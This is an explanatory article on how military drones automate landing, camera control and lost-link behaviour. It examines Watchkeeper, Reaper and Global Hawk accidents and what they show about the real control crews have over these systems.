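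Even at a field with no ground control station, people must refuel and rearm the aircraft and start its engine. In *SLR* (short for "satellite launch and recovery"), Munguia describes a portable control station that maintenance staff use to start the Reaper before transferring control to the distant crew. That crew then supervises taxiing, take-off and landing and can intervene if something looks unsafe. The portable station replaces the cockpit and ground antenna that a launch and recovery crew would have brought.

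The Air Force expects to send fewer people abroad as a result. In 2021 an officer at Creech told Rosado that the system would reduce the wing's deployed presence and make it harder for an enemy to target. After the satellite tests, Munguia reported that the wing still used launch and recovery crews but was switching to the new method, which it had tried in Red Flag, a two-week combat exercise. The wing was reworking its training for aircrew and maintenance staff, and it planned eventually to stop manual take-offs and landings. According to Cantwell, ordinary mission crews can now handle launch and recovery.

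General Atomics also advertises automatic landing on the Gray Eagle, the US Army's relative of the Predator, as does the Turkish company Baykar on its Bayraktar TB2 strike drone. Manufacturers' descriptions usually cover landings that go to plan, and are much less useful for working out what happens when a sensor gives a false reading or the crew switches off a warning. British investigators have published such details about the Watchkeeper, including individual thresholds in its software, because two of the aircraft flew into the runway under automatic control.

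### How a Watchkeeper lands

Thales UK adapted the Watchkeeper from the Hermes 450, a drone made by the Israeli company Elbit. Its designers intended from the start for it to land itself. An onboard computer moves all the control surfaces. The pilot can influence them only by sending commands to the computer, and cannot land the drone manually if the automatic landing fails.

A radar and a beacon beside the runway normally track the aircraft and supply steering information. If they fail, the computer uses satellite and inertial navigation instead. A normal landing then runs as follows:

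1. At the connect point, the last waypoint before the landing phase, the aircraft lowers its flaps and slows down. It switches on two laser altimeters, which measure height by reflecting a laser off the ground, and moves on to a 3-degree glideslope (the sloping path down to the runway).
2. At the final approach point, at least 1,200 metres from touchdown, holding the glideslope becomes the priority. From here the computer abandons the landing if the aircraft strays too far up, down or sideways.
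3. At the underrun point, between 500 and 2,000 metres from touchdown, the computer uses the laser altimeters to correct its height.
4. Seven metres above the runway, the aircraft halves its angle of descent and lines up its nose with the runway.
5. One metre above the runway, the software starts checking for a touchdown.
6. After a touchdown, the software checks for a bounce. Once it has registered the aircraft as on the ground, it uses the tail to push the nose down, which presses the nosewheel on to the runway for steering. The engine goes to idle, and a hook catches a cable across the runway.

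The software must detect touchdown correctly because pushing the nose down, which is useful on the runway, would be disastrous in the air. Many aircraft detect touchdown with a switch that closes when weight comes on to the wheels. A Watchkeeper prototype had one, but Thales replaced it with a calculation because similar switches had sometimes failed on the Hermes 450 and the British Army wanted to use rough airstrips that would make damage more likely. The nose leg has a switch that stops the radar and laser from transmitting on the ground, but the landing software does not use it.

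The software detects a touchdown from two movements. When the main wheels hit the runway, the impact jolts the aircraft upwards, and its nose then starts to drop. The software subtracts the pitch rate, in degrees per second, from a measure of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared. A falling nose has a negative pitch rate, so subtracting it increases the result. If the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the software registers a touchdown.

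The weakness is that a falling nose can produce a high total without any jolt. If the nose falls at 12 degrees per second, it adds 12, and the total passes 7 even if the acceleration term is as low as minus 4. The designers guarded against this by running the calculation only within a metre of the ground, but that works only if the aircraft measures its height correctly.

The aircraft can also abort a landing and go around automatically. The Defence Safety Authority lists 20 conditions that trigger this, including poor navigation accuracy, a failed altimeter and an excessive bounce. Crews can disable 12 of them individually by setting overrides beforehand. The "master override" disables all 20, leaving only the crew's own abort button to stop the landing.

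The individual overrides could also mislead the crew. The labels on two of them were swapped, a known fault, so a crew that wanted to disable the ground-proximity abort had to select "altitude deviation". And if a landing continued only because of an override, the crew's screen still showed the landing as aborted.

### WK031, October 2014

Watchkeeper drone WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. FlightGlobal reported the findings of the military's *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016). A civilian crew was flying the drone for training and decided to end the flight after 90 minutes because thunderstorms were forecast.

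The crew worried that a wet runway would upset the laser altimeters. Conflicting height readings would make the aircraft abort the landing, so they disabled that check with its own override. They then selected master override as well. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes this as an attempt to guarantee a landing before the storm arrived. Their wish to avoid a go-around was understandable, because it would have kept the aircraft in the air as the weather got worse.

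Master override also changes what happens if the altimeters fail or disagree after the underrun point. The software ignores both and uses satellite height instead, which may be several metres out. To allow for that error, it starts checking for a touchdown at 20 metres instead of one, which leaves much more time for it to mistake turbulence for a landing.

WK031 crashed this way when its movements in rough air close to the runway passed the threshold and the software registered a touchdown. The aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up when it pushed its nose down and dived into the ground. The crew's display showed that it had landed. They learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency, then tried to cut the engine, with no effect.

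### WK006, November 2015

On 2 November 2015, an Army crew lost WK006, a Watchkeeper drone, at Boscombe Down in southern England. The captain had 92 hours of live flying on the Watchkeeper. The pilot and the payload operator (the Army's name for the sensor operator) had fewer than 50 hours each and were on their first flight since finishing the conversion course. They took off in fog with visibility of 150 metres. The captain saw the cloud as a good opportunity to demonstrate the aircraft's radar, which can produce images through cloud.

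When the crew returned for landing, the radar and beacon beside the runway were not working, so the aircraft had to use satellite navigation. There was also cloud below the connect point. Reflections from cloud could make the laser altimeters indicate that the ground was dangerously close, so the crew followed the procedure on the Army's reference cards and selected "altitude deviation" to disable the ground-proximity abort.

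On the first approach, the altimeters read 0.53 and 0.85 metres when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up, passing the connect point. The software accepted those readings and began checking for a touchdown. The aircraft did not complete a landing within the 2.8-second limit, so the software aborted the landing and displayed "land status timeout". The crew repeated the order to land, in case the aircraft had not received it. The aircraft turned towards the start of its landing route instead of rejoining the approach, and the crew had to abort manually. As with the Global Hawk, the effect of the "land" command depended on where the aircraft was when it received it.

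The second approach went wrong in the same place. WK006 was above the glideslope when it reached the connect point, and it pitched down sharply to join the slope. This movement exceeded the touchdown threshold, so the software registered a touchdown and then a bounce, but the time ran out again and the aircraft aborted.

Each of these aborts had prevented a crash, but the crew could not have known that. From the ground control station, they saw only that the aircraft kept aborting its landings. They could not override the timeout individually, so their only way past it was master override. They discussed the problem with their authorising officer, who was responsible for approving the flight, and selected master override at about 15:45.

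| Time to impact | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62 seconds | 362 feet | Aircraft passes the connect point; altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres; software starts checking for a touchdown |
| 61 seconds | Falling | Aircraft pitches down to join the glideslope; software registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 59 seconds | Falling | Time limit expires; master override blocks the abort |
| 58 seconds | 325 feet | Software registers the end of the bounce and records the aircraft as on the ground |
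| 22 seconds | 136 feet | Altimeter readings fail a check; software stops using them; master override blocks another abort |
| 1.7 seconds | 23 feet | Aircraft reaches the height for flattening its descent; software skips to the actions that follow a touchdown and pushes the nose down |
| 0 seconds | 0 feet | Aircraft hits the runway 35 degrees nose down |

WK006 flew steadily down the glideslope for 57 seconds while its computer wrongly recorded it as being on the ground. The error had no visible effect at first, because the software acts on that record only after the aircraft reaches the height at which it flattens its descent. The aircraft was damaged beyond economical repair, but no one was hurt.

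The investigators identified three direct causes: the cloud at the connect point, the use of laser altimeter readings there, and the software's logic. The altimeters have an effective range of 30 metres according to the aircraft's manual, or 50 metres according to their manufacturer. The connect point was about 110 metres up, so any reading there was much more likely to come from cloud than from the ground. Comparing the readings with the aircraft's barometric or satellite height would have exposed the error, but the software did not do this at that point.

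The ground proximity and time limit safety checks were both responding to the false height. The crew disabled the first because they knew cloud set it off. They disabled the second without knowing why it kept stopping the landing. Master override also disabled the altimeter check at 136 feet. If the crew had been able to override the time limit alone, that check would have aborted the landing.

### What the crews had been taught

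Master override was meant for unusual cases. A Thales presentation in March 2015, after the loss of WK031, recommended it where a go-around might increase the risk to life. WK006 was not an obvious case for using it, because the aircraft had taken off with about 14 hours of fuel and had used less than five hours' worth. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of waiting for a gap in the weather, and the crew did not call the Met Office.

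The captain told investigators that he felt pressure to land within the crew's duty period and before dark. The investigators judged that the crew had plenty of duty time left and that the airfield would probably have extended its landing slot. But waiting might not have been enough, because an hour after the crash the cloud base had risen only to about 200 feet, still well below the connect point.

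Advice would have helped the crew of WK006 more than better weather. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) points out that the crew of an unmanned aircraft can consult commanders and the manufacturer during a flight, as the Royal Air Force's Reaper crews routinely do, but no one did so for WK006. The authorising officer had 435 hours on the Watchkeeper, but he had taken only a general course in authorising flights, with no training specific to the role on this aircraft. He did not put on a headset, so he could not discuss the problem fully with the crew. The investigators considered the choice of master override premature and found that the authorising officer was not well equipped to step in.

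Few of the people above him knew the aircraft well. The flying supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and did not learn of the problem until the aircraft crashed. The Army considered the qualification desirable for 11 supervisory and safety posts, but nobody in those posts had it. It relied on a few instructors and Thales employees for knowledge of the aircraft.

The written guidance was also misleading. It set no formal limit on cloud or visibility for landing, and the technical manual and the reference cards gave different versions of the low-cloud procedure. The captain checked for weather restrictions before the flight and found none that prevented it. The investigators concluded that because a low-cloud procedure existed, the crew saw landing in low cloud as safe and normal.

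Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, wrote that since 2013 Thales had restricted its own landings at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point, The Register reported. Thales had not passed the restriction on to the Army crews at Boscombe Down. Garwood also rejected the description of the Watchkeeper in Thales's documents as an all-weather aircraft. After another Watchkeeper crashed in March 2017, Lieutenant General Felton, who was by then responsible for the Authority's report, wrote that the Ministry of Defence and Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the system, according to Janes.

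### When an abort or override counts as control

The crew of WK006 could have stopped the final landing, so they still had a veto under the distinction Saget and colleagues drew between automatic landings. Their abort button still worked under master override, and any abort resets the touchdown record to "in air". If they had pressed it during those 57 seconds, the aircraft would have climbed away with the error cleared.

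An abort button gives a crew real control only if they can tell when to press it, and this crew had little reason to press it. The aircraft was holding its glideslope, and their screens had shown a brief "air jump" message, meaning a bounce, and the same timeout caution as on the earlier approaches. To recognise the danger, they needed to know that the computer had registered a landing at 325 feet.

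The abort command also has to reach the aircraft in time. WK006 hit the runway 1.7 seconds after it began its final sequence. Over a satellite link with a two-second delay, it would have crashed before any command from the crew could take effect. Munguia writes that Reaper crews can "intervene immediately", but that can only refer to when they send the command. A crew flying by satellite can break off an approach while the aircraft is still high enough for the delay not to matter, but in the last few seconds their command would arrive too late.

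Despite its name, master override gave the crew of WK006 no new control over pitch, speed or the final descent. It disabled the checks that could interrupt the landing software, so the software could continue when a check would otherwise have stopped it. An override gives operators control when they know which of the computer's decisions they are replacing and have a reason to replace it. A Global Hawk pilot who blocks a go-around to keep the aircraft out of ice meets that standard. The WK006 crew did not, because they disabled 20 checks to get past one that they did not understand.

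Crews can also intervene when they should leave the aircraft alone. Another Watchkeeper, WK050, had begun an automatic go-around at West Wales Airport when its pilot cut the engine. Forces News reported that it glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond its intended landing place. The investigators found that if the crew had not taken control, the aircraft would have completed the go-around and could have tried to land again.

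Judging when to step in therefore requires knowing well what a normal landing looks like and what the aircraft will do next. Reaper pilots used to learn some of this by landing manually, but only if they served in launch and recovery crews. Munguia notes that most Reaper aircrew had never launched or landed the aircraft when the Air Force began preparing them to supervise automatic takeoffs and landings.

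## Who controls the camera?

If a drone has a separate sensor operator, that person normally controls the camera. According to MOS Roadmap's *1U071*, a copy of the US Air Force's description of the job, sensor operators work in "manual or computer-assisted modes". In the assisted modes, software helps point the camera. On some aircraft, a planner chooses most of the pictures before take-off.

Most camera automation helps operators point the camera, but not interpret the picture. A tracker can keep a truck in the middle of the screen for an hour, but someone still has to decide whether the truck belongs to an army or a farmer. Object-detection software helps with both tasks, because it suggests where to look based on an estimate of what is in the picture.

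### From hand steering to planned scanning

In the simplest arrangement, the operator aims and zooms the camera entirely by hand. On the Reaper, the operator also chooses between cameras. According to the U.S. Air Force, one turret holds infrared, daylight and low-light cameras as well as lasers.

STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets a ground station work with different countries' drones, includes several ways to steer the camera by hand. The operator can set the camera's angle relative to the aircraft, in which case the view swings whenever the aircraft turns. They can also command how fast the camera turns, relative to either the aircraft or a stabilised reference that doesn't turn with it.

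Steering the camera by hand depends on the operator's attention. An operator who zooms in on one doorway can't see a car arriving at the other end of the street. The Civil Air Patrol tells operators in its draft *Thermal Imaging System Operator In-Flight Guide* (2023) to zoom in, identify the object and zoom out again. The Civil Air Patrol is a US Air Force auxiliary that flies crewed light aircraft, so its cameras may differ in detail from those on military drones.

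The next step up is to lock the camera onto a ground coordinate. The operator chooses the point, and the software keeps adjusting the camera's angle as the aircraft moves. To do this, it needs the position of the aircraft, the direction of the turret, and the latitude, longitude and height of the point. The calculation also works in reverse. The Civil Air Patrol's system measures the distance to an object with a laser, then combines it with the camera angle and the aircraft's position to get the object's coordinates. (A Reaper crew surveying a runway by camera presumably relies on something similar.)

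Small errors in these inputs can point the camera far off target. From 5 km away, an error of half a degree shifts the aim sideways by about 44 metres. If the stored height of the point is wrong by 50 metres and the camera is looking down at 20 degrees, the camera will aim about 137 metres too far or too short. Jamming satellite navigation can also leave the software without the aircraft's position. If the object leaves, even a perfectly locked camera will keep pointing at the same spot until the operator moves it.

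A tracker deals with that last problem by following the object itself. The operator picks the object and the tracking method, then checks that the tracker is still following the right thing. The software doesn't need to know what the object is. The Civil Air Patrol's tracker looks for differences in contrast, and its guide warns that there is no "find the survivor" feature. It has three methods:

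- **Scene mode** uses features across the whole picture to hold the view steady. It suits an aircraft circling a fixed place and doesn't follow moving objects.
- **Correlation mode** compares each new picture with a stored template of the object, and updates the template as the object's appearance changes.
- **Centroid mode** follows the centre of a shape that stands out from its background. It copes well with changes in size, but works best in an uncluttered scene.

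If something blocks the view, a tracker can "coast", or keep tracking without a clear picture until the object reappears. It can then jump to another vehicle. For example, if a car drives under a bridge beside a van of similar brightness and the van comes out first, a tracker in centroid mode can lock onto the van. The Civil Air Patrol warns of this kind of mistake in cluttered scenes and suggests shrinking the tracker's search window.

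A tracker can also lose its lock, for example if the operator zooms too quickly or switches cameras. This is easier to deal with than a jump to the wrong vehicle, because the operator can see that the camera has stopped following anything. After a jump, the screen still shows a vehicle in the centre, and the operator has to notice that it is a different one. That is hard if the two look alike, and missing the change is much more serious if the crew is preparing an attack. The Civil Air Patrol advises, in capital letters, not to rely on the tracker.

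A delayed radio link can also make the camera follow the wrong thing. Under STANAG 4586, the camera locks onto whatever is at the centre of its view when the command arrives. Over a satellite link with a two-second delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 28 metres between when the operator sees it and when the camera responds. If the camera is still and the operator presses the button as the car crosses the centre of the screen, the camera may lock onto the road behind it or the next car.

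For a planned scan, the operator or a planner decides before the flight which places the camera will cover. Under NATO's standard, a plan can attach camera actions to points along the route, such as setting the zoom, focus and downward angle. A separate command switches the camera between its preplanned and manual modes. During the flight, the operator checks the pictures and can take over if one is blurred or cloud covers the site.

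The planner has to trade detail against coverage. From 5 km away, a camera with a 2-degree field of view captures a strip about 175 metres wide, so covering a square 10 km across would take 58 passes with no overlap. Widening the view to 20 degrees cuts this to six passes, but each vehicle then appears about a tenth as wide in the picture. A scan can cover a whole area and still miss a target that was too small to recognise or that moved into a strip the camera had already covered.

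### When the camera steers the aircraft

The aircraft's position limits what its camera captures, so someone, usually the pilot, has to fly to a place with a good view. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-2RQ-4V2* (2024), the manual for grading Global Hawk crews, requires the pilot to put the aircraft where the sensors can work best. Pilots lose marks if their manoeuvres interfere with taking pictures.

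Software can also link the camera's target to the flight path. The operator picks a point to watch, and the software makes it the centre of an orbit. The operator may set the orbit's radius, height, speed and direction of turn, or the system may supply them. The autopilot then flies the circle while the camera stays locked on the point.

The radius and height of an aircraft's circle determine its camera's angle and distance from the point being circled. Over flat ground, an aircraft at height *h* and radius *r* points its camera down at an angle whose tangent is *h/r*. At a height and radius of 1,000 metres, the angle is 45 degrees and the point is 1,414 metres away. Halving the radius steepens the angle to 63 degrees and shortens the distance to 1,118 metres. The steeper angle helps the camera see over a wall, but shows more of a vehicle's roof and less of its side. An aircraft with a wide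 turning circle, such as the Global Hawk, gives its operators less choice of angle.

STANAG 4586 lists a flight mode called "Slave to Sensor" but doesn't define it, and leaves manufacturers to decide how each mode works. Some small military drones already have a version of this mode, including those with the "camera guide" function that Defense Update describes. Zyga proposed it as a future upgrade for the RQ-21A in the Marine Corps Gazette in 2020. He wanted operators to plan a camera pattern and have the aircraft fly accordingly.

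Coupling the aircraft's route to its camera saves work, especially for a crew of one, but whoever picks the point to watch also chooses the route. A sensor operator concentrating on a building may not notice that the aircraft's new orbit crosses a border or passes behind a hill, so someone still has to watch the map. If the camera is tracking a car, the aircraft follows the car, and if the tracker switches to the wrong vehicle, the aircraft follows that one instead.

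### Live requests and planned pictures

The Reaper's crew mostly controls the camera live. They watch the video and can redirect the camera when a commander or a soldier on the ground asks for something. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires the pilot to make sure the crew uses the best route, sensors and altitude for finding the target and avoiding threats. The crew can also change the mission in flight if it is safe.

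This takes a lot of attention, though the Air Force doesn't always require two people. The sensor operator's seat may be empty above 2,000 feet and outside critical phases of flight. A ground lock helps then because it can keep the camera on a building while the pilot flies, but the pilot still has to notice if something happens there.

Global Hawk crews work mainly from a planned list of pictures. According to Air Combat Command, the sensor operator plans the collection, assigns the sensors, checks the quality of the results and sends out the data. The aircraft takes the pictures as it follows its stored flight plan, and planners can arrange the route around the places they want to photograph.

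The operator can still change the list. The 2024 grading manual includes tests of whether sensor operators can add or remove pictures during a flight and handle unplanned and urgent targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an example from Afghanistan, where the Air Force redirected a Global Hawk to photograph an aircraft crash. Rescuers had the pictures by the time they heard about the crash.

In 2010, changing one picture on a Global Hawk mission was much easier than changing the whole mission. The Air Force's test centre ran trials of the Block 30 version between October and December that year. The *RQ-4B Global Hawk Block 30 Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2011), from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that the aircraft could handle planned pictures and ordinary unplanned requests, but that sending and processing the images took too long for some urgent targets. Planning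 an entirely new mission took four weeks, and the report recommended developing a way to upload new plans after take-off.

The office also found that the aircraft could photograph chosen spots well but lacked the wide-area search capability the Air Force had required. The crew therefore had to know where to point the sensors. The daylight camera gave useful pictures at up to 80 km and the imaging radar at up to 200 km, with less detail at long range.

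Published success rates for this kind of work can be misleading. Air Force officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the production Global Hawk had collected more than 96 percent of a "target deck" of some 5,000 images in southwest Asia. In the 2010 trials, flights at up to three a week provided only 42 percent of the coverage time commanders had requested, largely because aircraft broke down or turned back. Both figures could be accurate, since the first is a share of images and the second a share of hours, but neither measures whether anyone interpreted the images correctly.

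People outside the crew often interpret the images. In the trials, the crew controlled the aircraft from a ground station at Beale Air Force Base, and an Air Force operations centre in Nevada told them what to collect. Air Force and Army intelligence analysts at separate sites then studied the images. A Global Hawk's sensor operator can check that an image is sharp while someone else decides what it shows.

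### How two people can share one aircraft

STANAG 4586 makes this kind of sharing possible between units, and even between countries. Its third edition, which EverySpec's *STANAG 4586* page dates to November 2012, defines five levels of interoperability. GlobalSpec lists a later version from April 2017. The levels in the third edition are:

| Level | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's images and related data indirectly, through someone else |
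| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as the camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft in flight, but not launch or recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

In this edition, the levels are independent, so a person can fly the aircraft without controlling the camera. The older levels in *Interoperability Levels*, a slide that the Federation of American Scientists hosts, were cumulative, so a pilot at level 4 also had control of the camera. This edition more accurately describes a crew that splits these jobs, and also lets a user monitor a function without controlling it.

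Suppose an army unit wants to watch a road, and an air base 100 km away is flying the drone. The unit requests level 3 control of the camera through its ground station. If the camera is free, the drone's interface software can grant the request while the air base keeps level 4 control. An army operator can then turn the camera towards the road, and a patrol with a level 2 receiver can watch the video directly. If the drone has two cameras, the standard treats them as separate stations on the aircraft, so a different user could control each one.

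The army operator can choose where to look only within limits set by the pilot. If a hill blocks the view of the road, the operator has to ask the air base to move the aircraft, and the pilot may refuse because of weather or other traffic. Coupling the flight to the camera would remove the delay of asking, but it would give the army operator indirect control of the aircraft's route, which the air base is supposed to control at level 4. Two units that share a drone therefore need to agree on whether coupling is on.

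They also need to agree who has priority. If one station already controls the camera, the interface software rejects a second station's request unless that station sends an override. The override applies to the function requested, so a commander could take control of the camera without taking over the flying. Stations can monitor these exchanges to find out who controls what. But the standard doesn't set out how units should divide the work or how skilled an operator needs to be, and an override can be valid even if the person sending it doesn't have a better view of the battle.

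### Software that suggests where to look

Detection software searches the images for objects of interest and points them out to the operator, which is called cueing. The operator then decides whether to look more closely and whether the software is right.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Sensor Modernization for MQ-9 Reaper Adopts Open Systems Technology* (2024) reports that the US Air Force has received five prototype computers for the Reaper that process data from several sensors together and scan the images automatically. The institute and its partners spent two and a half years developing them. Nick Algren, the Air Force's programme manager and a former Reaper operator, said the computers would find items of interest faster and reduce the sensor operator's workload. He stressed that they did not make the aircraft autonomous.

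The institute gave no figures for how often the software misses an object or marks the wrong one, so it's hard to know how much work the prototypes would save. The new design lets the Air Force update its algorithms every week. That should help it correct mistakes quickly, but an update could change which mistakes the software makes, and operators would have to adjust how much they trust it.

The 2010 Global Hawk trials show why such figures matter, although they concern radio signals rather than pictures. The aircraft's receiver automatically searched for radar and communications signals. It detected 62 percent of the threat radar signals and identified 79 percent of those, or about half of the total. Detection rates varied widely, reaching at least 70 percent for only 15 of the 32 types and modes of radar.

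Results for communications were worse. The receiver detected 3,601 of 10,719 scripted transmissions, or 34 percent. It estimated only 14 areas where a transmitter might be, and only seven of them contained the transmitter. An operator who pointed the camera at all 14 would have been looking in the wrong place half the time.

Only 40 of 152 test scenarios involving radar signals led to the intelligence report that the testers expected. DOT&E blamed poor training and undeveloped procedures as well as technical faults. Most of the operators had never attempted a complete, realistic mission with the receiver before these trials.

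Even much more accurate software can give mostly false alarms if its targets are rare. For example, a drone might scan 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers. If its software detects 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly marks 1 percent of the other vehicles, it will produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 will be right. The operator will get no alert for the tenth launcher.

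The operator can correct false alarms by examining each alert and rejecting most of them, but this will not reveal the missed launcher. To find it, the operator has to search the places where the software marked nothing, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Making the software more sensitive would catch more launchers, but it would usually add false alarms too.

False alarms matter more if the software can redirect the camera without an operator's approval. In one mission that Zyga proposed in 2020 for future Marine Corps drones, the drone would search between two places for up to six hours. If it saw behaviour that matched its library of targets, it would stop searching and watch that target for two hours, sending its location every five minutes. One false match could use up a third of the search time. Zyga's plan also allowed for conditions under which an operator would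 have to approve or reject the software's classification of a target. The operator could then correct a false match before the camera spent two hours on it, provided the drone could send the picture back.

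## What does the drone do when the radio link fails?

When a drone loses its uplink, it automatically switches to its lost-link logic, the stored rules for flying without commands. These rules may send it home, keep it circling or let it continue its mission. The people who wrote the rules and entered the settings determined the mode in advance, and the crew cannot change it until the link returns.

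The main aim is to keep the aircraft predictable. That is why every drone needs an automatic means of recovery, according to *System Considerations*, a US Navy training text. Controllers can keep other aircraft away from the drone if they know where it will go next.

If only the downlink fails, the aircraft still responds to commands, but the crew can't see what it is doing. The procedure for Reaper and Predator crews is to cut the uplink themselves, which forces the aircraft onto its stored route. Flying a known route is usually safer than following commands from a crew that can't see their effect.

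### The Reaper's sequence

The U.S. Air Force describes what a Reaper does without its uplink:

1. The flight computer waits for a set period, called the arming time, in case the uplink comes back.
2. If the aircraft is below a stored height, the initial lost-link altitude, it climbs towards a waypoint on a stored heading. This heading usually matches the runway's.
3. Once it reaches that waypoint and altitude, it begins its emergency mission, the stored fallback route.
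4. If the uplink returns at any point, the computer cancels the lost-link logic. The pilot then has live control again, unless the aircraft was already in autonomous flight when the link failed.

If the link fails during take-off or landing, the aircraft follows a more urgent procedure called "high-speed lost-link logic". It sets its engine to full power and climbs away from the ground, people and buildings without any input from the pilot.

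If the arming time is too short, a flicker in the signal can make the aircraft abandon its task, but if it is too long, an aircraft near the ground spends those seconds with nobody controlling it. A brief interruption can also affect settings unrelated to flying. The U.S. Air Force warns Reaper crews practising attacks that a momentary "link hit" may switch the aircraft from the training laser to the real targeting laser.

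Different people decide parts of this sequence at different times. Engineers fixed the order of the steps when they wrote the flight software. Each base sets the initial lost-link altitude in its local procedures, which the commander of the operations group approves. The crew, or colleagues planning for them, set up the emergency mission before the flight.

The U.S. Air Force requires pilots to revise the emergency mission during the flight for weather, threats, terrain and restricted airspace, because a route that was safe at take-off may lead through a thunderstorm six hours later. Crews check the mission's status at least once an hour. On the way home from a distant area, they delete each waypoint as the aircraft passes it, until the whole stored route lies within direct radio range of the launch and recovery crew, typically 70 nautical miles. Otherwise, a Reaper that lost its link near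 the runway might fly back towards the distant area.

A Reaper did so on 6 May 2017, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*. A launch and recovery crew had taken over the aircraft to land it, and the pilot tried to send it a new emergency mission suited to the airfield. His display briefly showed "Emergency Mission Transmitting", but the transfer failed. Another Reaper, transmitting on high power from the ground, then interfered with the downlink. About a minute later the crew cut the uplink, as the procedure required. This should have sent the aircraft along the new route.

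The aircraft followed the mission crew's old route instead, away from the airfield and with its downlink transmitters off. The mission crew had not deleted the waypoints behind the aircraft, which did not have enough fuel to visit them all and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. The mission crew could not intervene by satellite because the launch and recovery crew had switched off the aircraft's satellite modem before landing. Crews commonly did this to free their colleagues for other work.

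The lost-link logic worked correctly on that flight, but the lost-link plan loaded on the aircraft was different from the pilot's. The message on his display meant only that the ground station was transmitting.

### Hold, return, land or continue

Small drones usually have a simpler set of responses, and the operator selects one before the flight. Common responses are to hold position, return, land or continue the mission.

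Holding gives the link time to recover, but it can be dangerous if the drone has no instruction to do anything else. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* warns operators to check their settings before pausing the company's Evo drone in flight. If they have disabled its response to a lost link and the link then fails, the drone stays in Hold mode and the pilot cannot order it out.

The US military's RQ-7B Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, waits 15 seconds for a lost link to return, then flies straight to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" and circles there, according to the *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*. After an hour without a link, it stops its engine and opens a parachute. The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground, so the Shadow circles no higher than 2,000 feet. A planner stores these instructions before launch, and chooses the holding point knowing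 that the aircraft will come down there if the link doesn't return.

A drone that can find its way home can be set to return when the radio link fails. On the X10, a small quadcopter, the operator chooses beforehand how fast it will fly back, how high it will climb first, and whether it will navigate by satellite or camera, according to Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024). The camera option lets it return to a known place without satellite navigation. It plans a path around obstacles and lands by itself.

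Landing on the spot is more of a last resort. DroneUp, a civil operator, describes a drone that does this if it loses both its radio link and its satellite position, because it then has no reliable way to fly anywhere else. It may drift with the wind as it descends, which the company warns could damage the aircraft or injure people.

With the fourth setting, continue, the drone carries on with its mission when the link is lost. DeltaQuad makes this the default for any Evo Tactical that is following a mission plan. The company expects the link to drop out on missions that use the drone's "stealth switch", so ending the mission each time would defeat the purpose.

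Jamming makes the continue setting more attractive, because the other three work best when the link has failed by accident. A drone that holds its position in a jammed area may wait there until its battery runs down. One that returns gives up its mission whenever the enemy jams the link, and it needs another way to navigate if satellite signals are jammed too. One that lands may end up in enemy hands. A drone that continues can still finish its job, but nobody can correct it or call it off.

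The war in Ukraine has pushed manufacturers to make drones less dependent on the radio link. Art Stout of Teledyne FLIR, which makes cameras and image-recognition software for drones, told Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends* that jamming basically disables drones that require an operator. He said this had created a need for drones that can complete a mission alone, and that the war had sped up development by about five years. Miguel Ángel de Frutos Carro of the autopilot maker UAV Navigation also said a drone must be able to finish its mission without satellite navigation or a link to its station.

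A drone on the continue setting may also come to do more than follow a fixed route. Stout described drones that find their position by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with a map. He also described scripts in which the operator specifies before launch how the drone should respond to particular objects, for instance by circling, photographing or, if the drone is armed, attacking them. With such a script, the crew makes some of its decisions during planning, before anyone knows what the drone will find.

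It is hard to judge how far this had changed practice at the front by 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems quotes companies that sell the technology but gives no figures for how many drones in Ukraine continue after losing their links. The demand is plausible, since an operator can't control a drone that can't receive commands. But the fact that a drone can fly on alone doesn't show that soldiers usually set it to do so.

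### Kanoya, 22 August 2023

Lost-link logic can also fail when the link comes back. On 22 August 2023, a Reaper was returning to Kanoya Air Base in Japan from a mission in the Pacific. A launch and recovery crew took control about 16 minutes before landing. The pilot was a qualified instructor with more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper, and the sensor operator had almost 200. According to the U.S. Air Force, the pilot intended to use the automatic landing system, but the aircraft was too far above the glideslope, so he landed it by hand.

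| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | Touches down normally and begins to slow | Pilot pulls the throttle lever back to ground idle, as the procedure requires |
| 02:02:14 | Uplink fails; engine goes to full power for a go-around | Station beeps and shows a red "uplink-LOST" warning; picture changes from daylight to infrared |
| 02:02:23 | Lifts off again | Lever still at idle |
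| 02:02:29 | Uplink returns; engine power drops to match the lever | Lever still at idle |
| 02:02:33 | Reaches its highest point, stalls and starts to descend | Lever still at idle |
| 02:02:40 | Still descending | Pilot pushes the lever fully forward and commands a steep climb |
| 02:02:44 | Hits the runway | |

The impact damaged the landing gear. The aircraft then ran off the runway and struck a light box, which cut off its left wingtip. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost a $21.5 million aircraft.

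The lost-link logic had worked until 02:02:29. It had put the slowing aircraft back in the air and had it climbing at full power. Then the uplink returned and the fourth step of the sequence applied. Because the pilot had been landing by hand when the link failed, the aircraft went straight back to live control and used the throttle setting he had chosen for rolling along the runway.

Because the pilot had chosen to land by hand, the lever controlled the engine when the link returned. It would not have done so if the aircraft had been landing automatically when the link failed. Landing by hand was reasonable because the aircraft was too high, and on almost any other landing this consequence would not have mattered.

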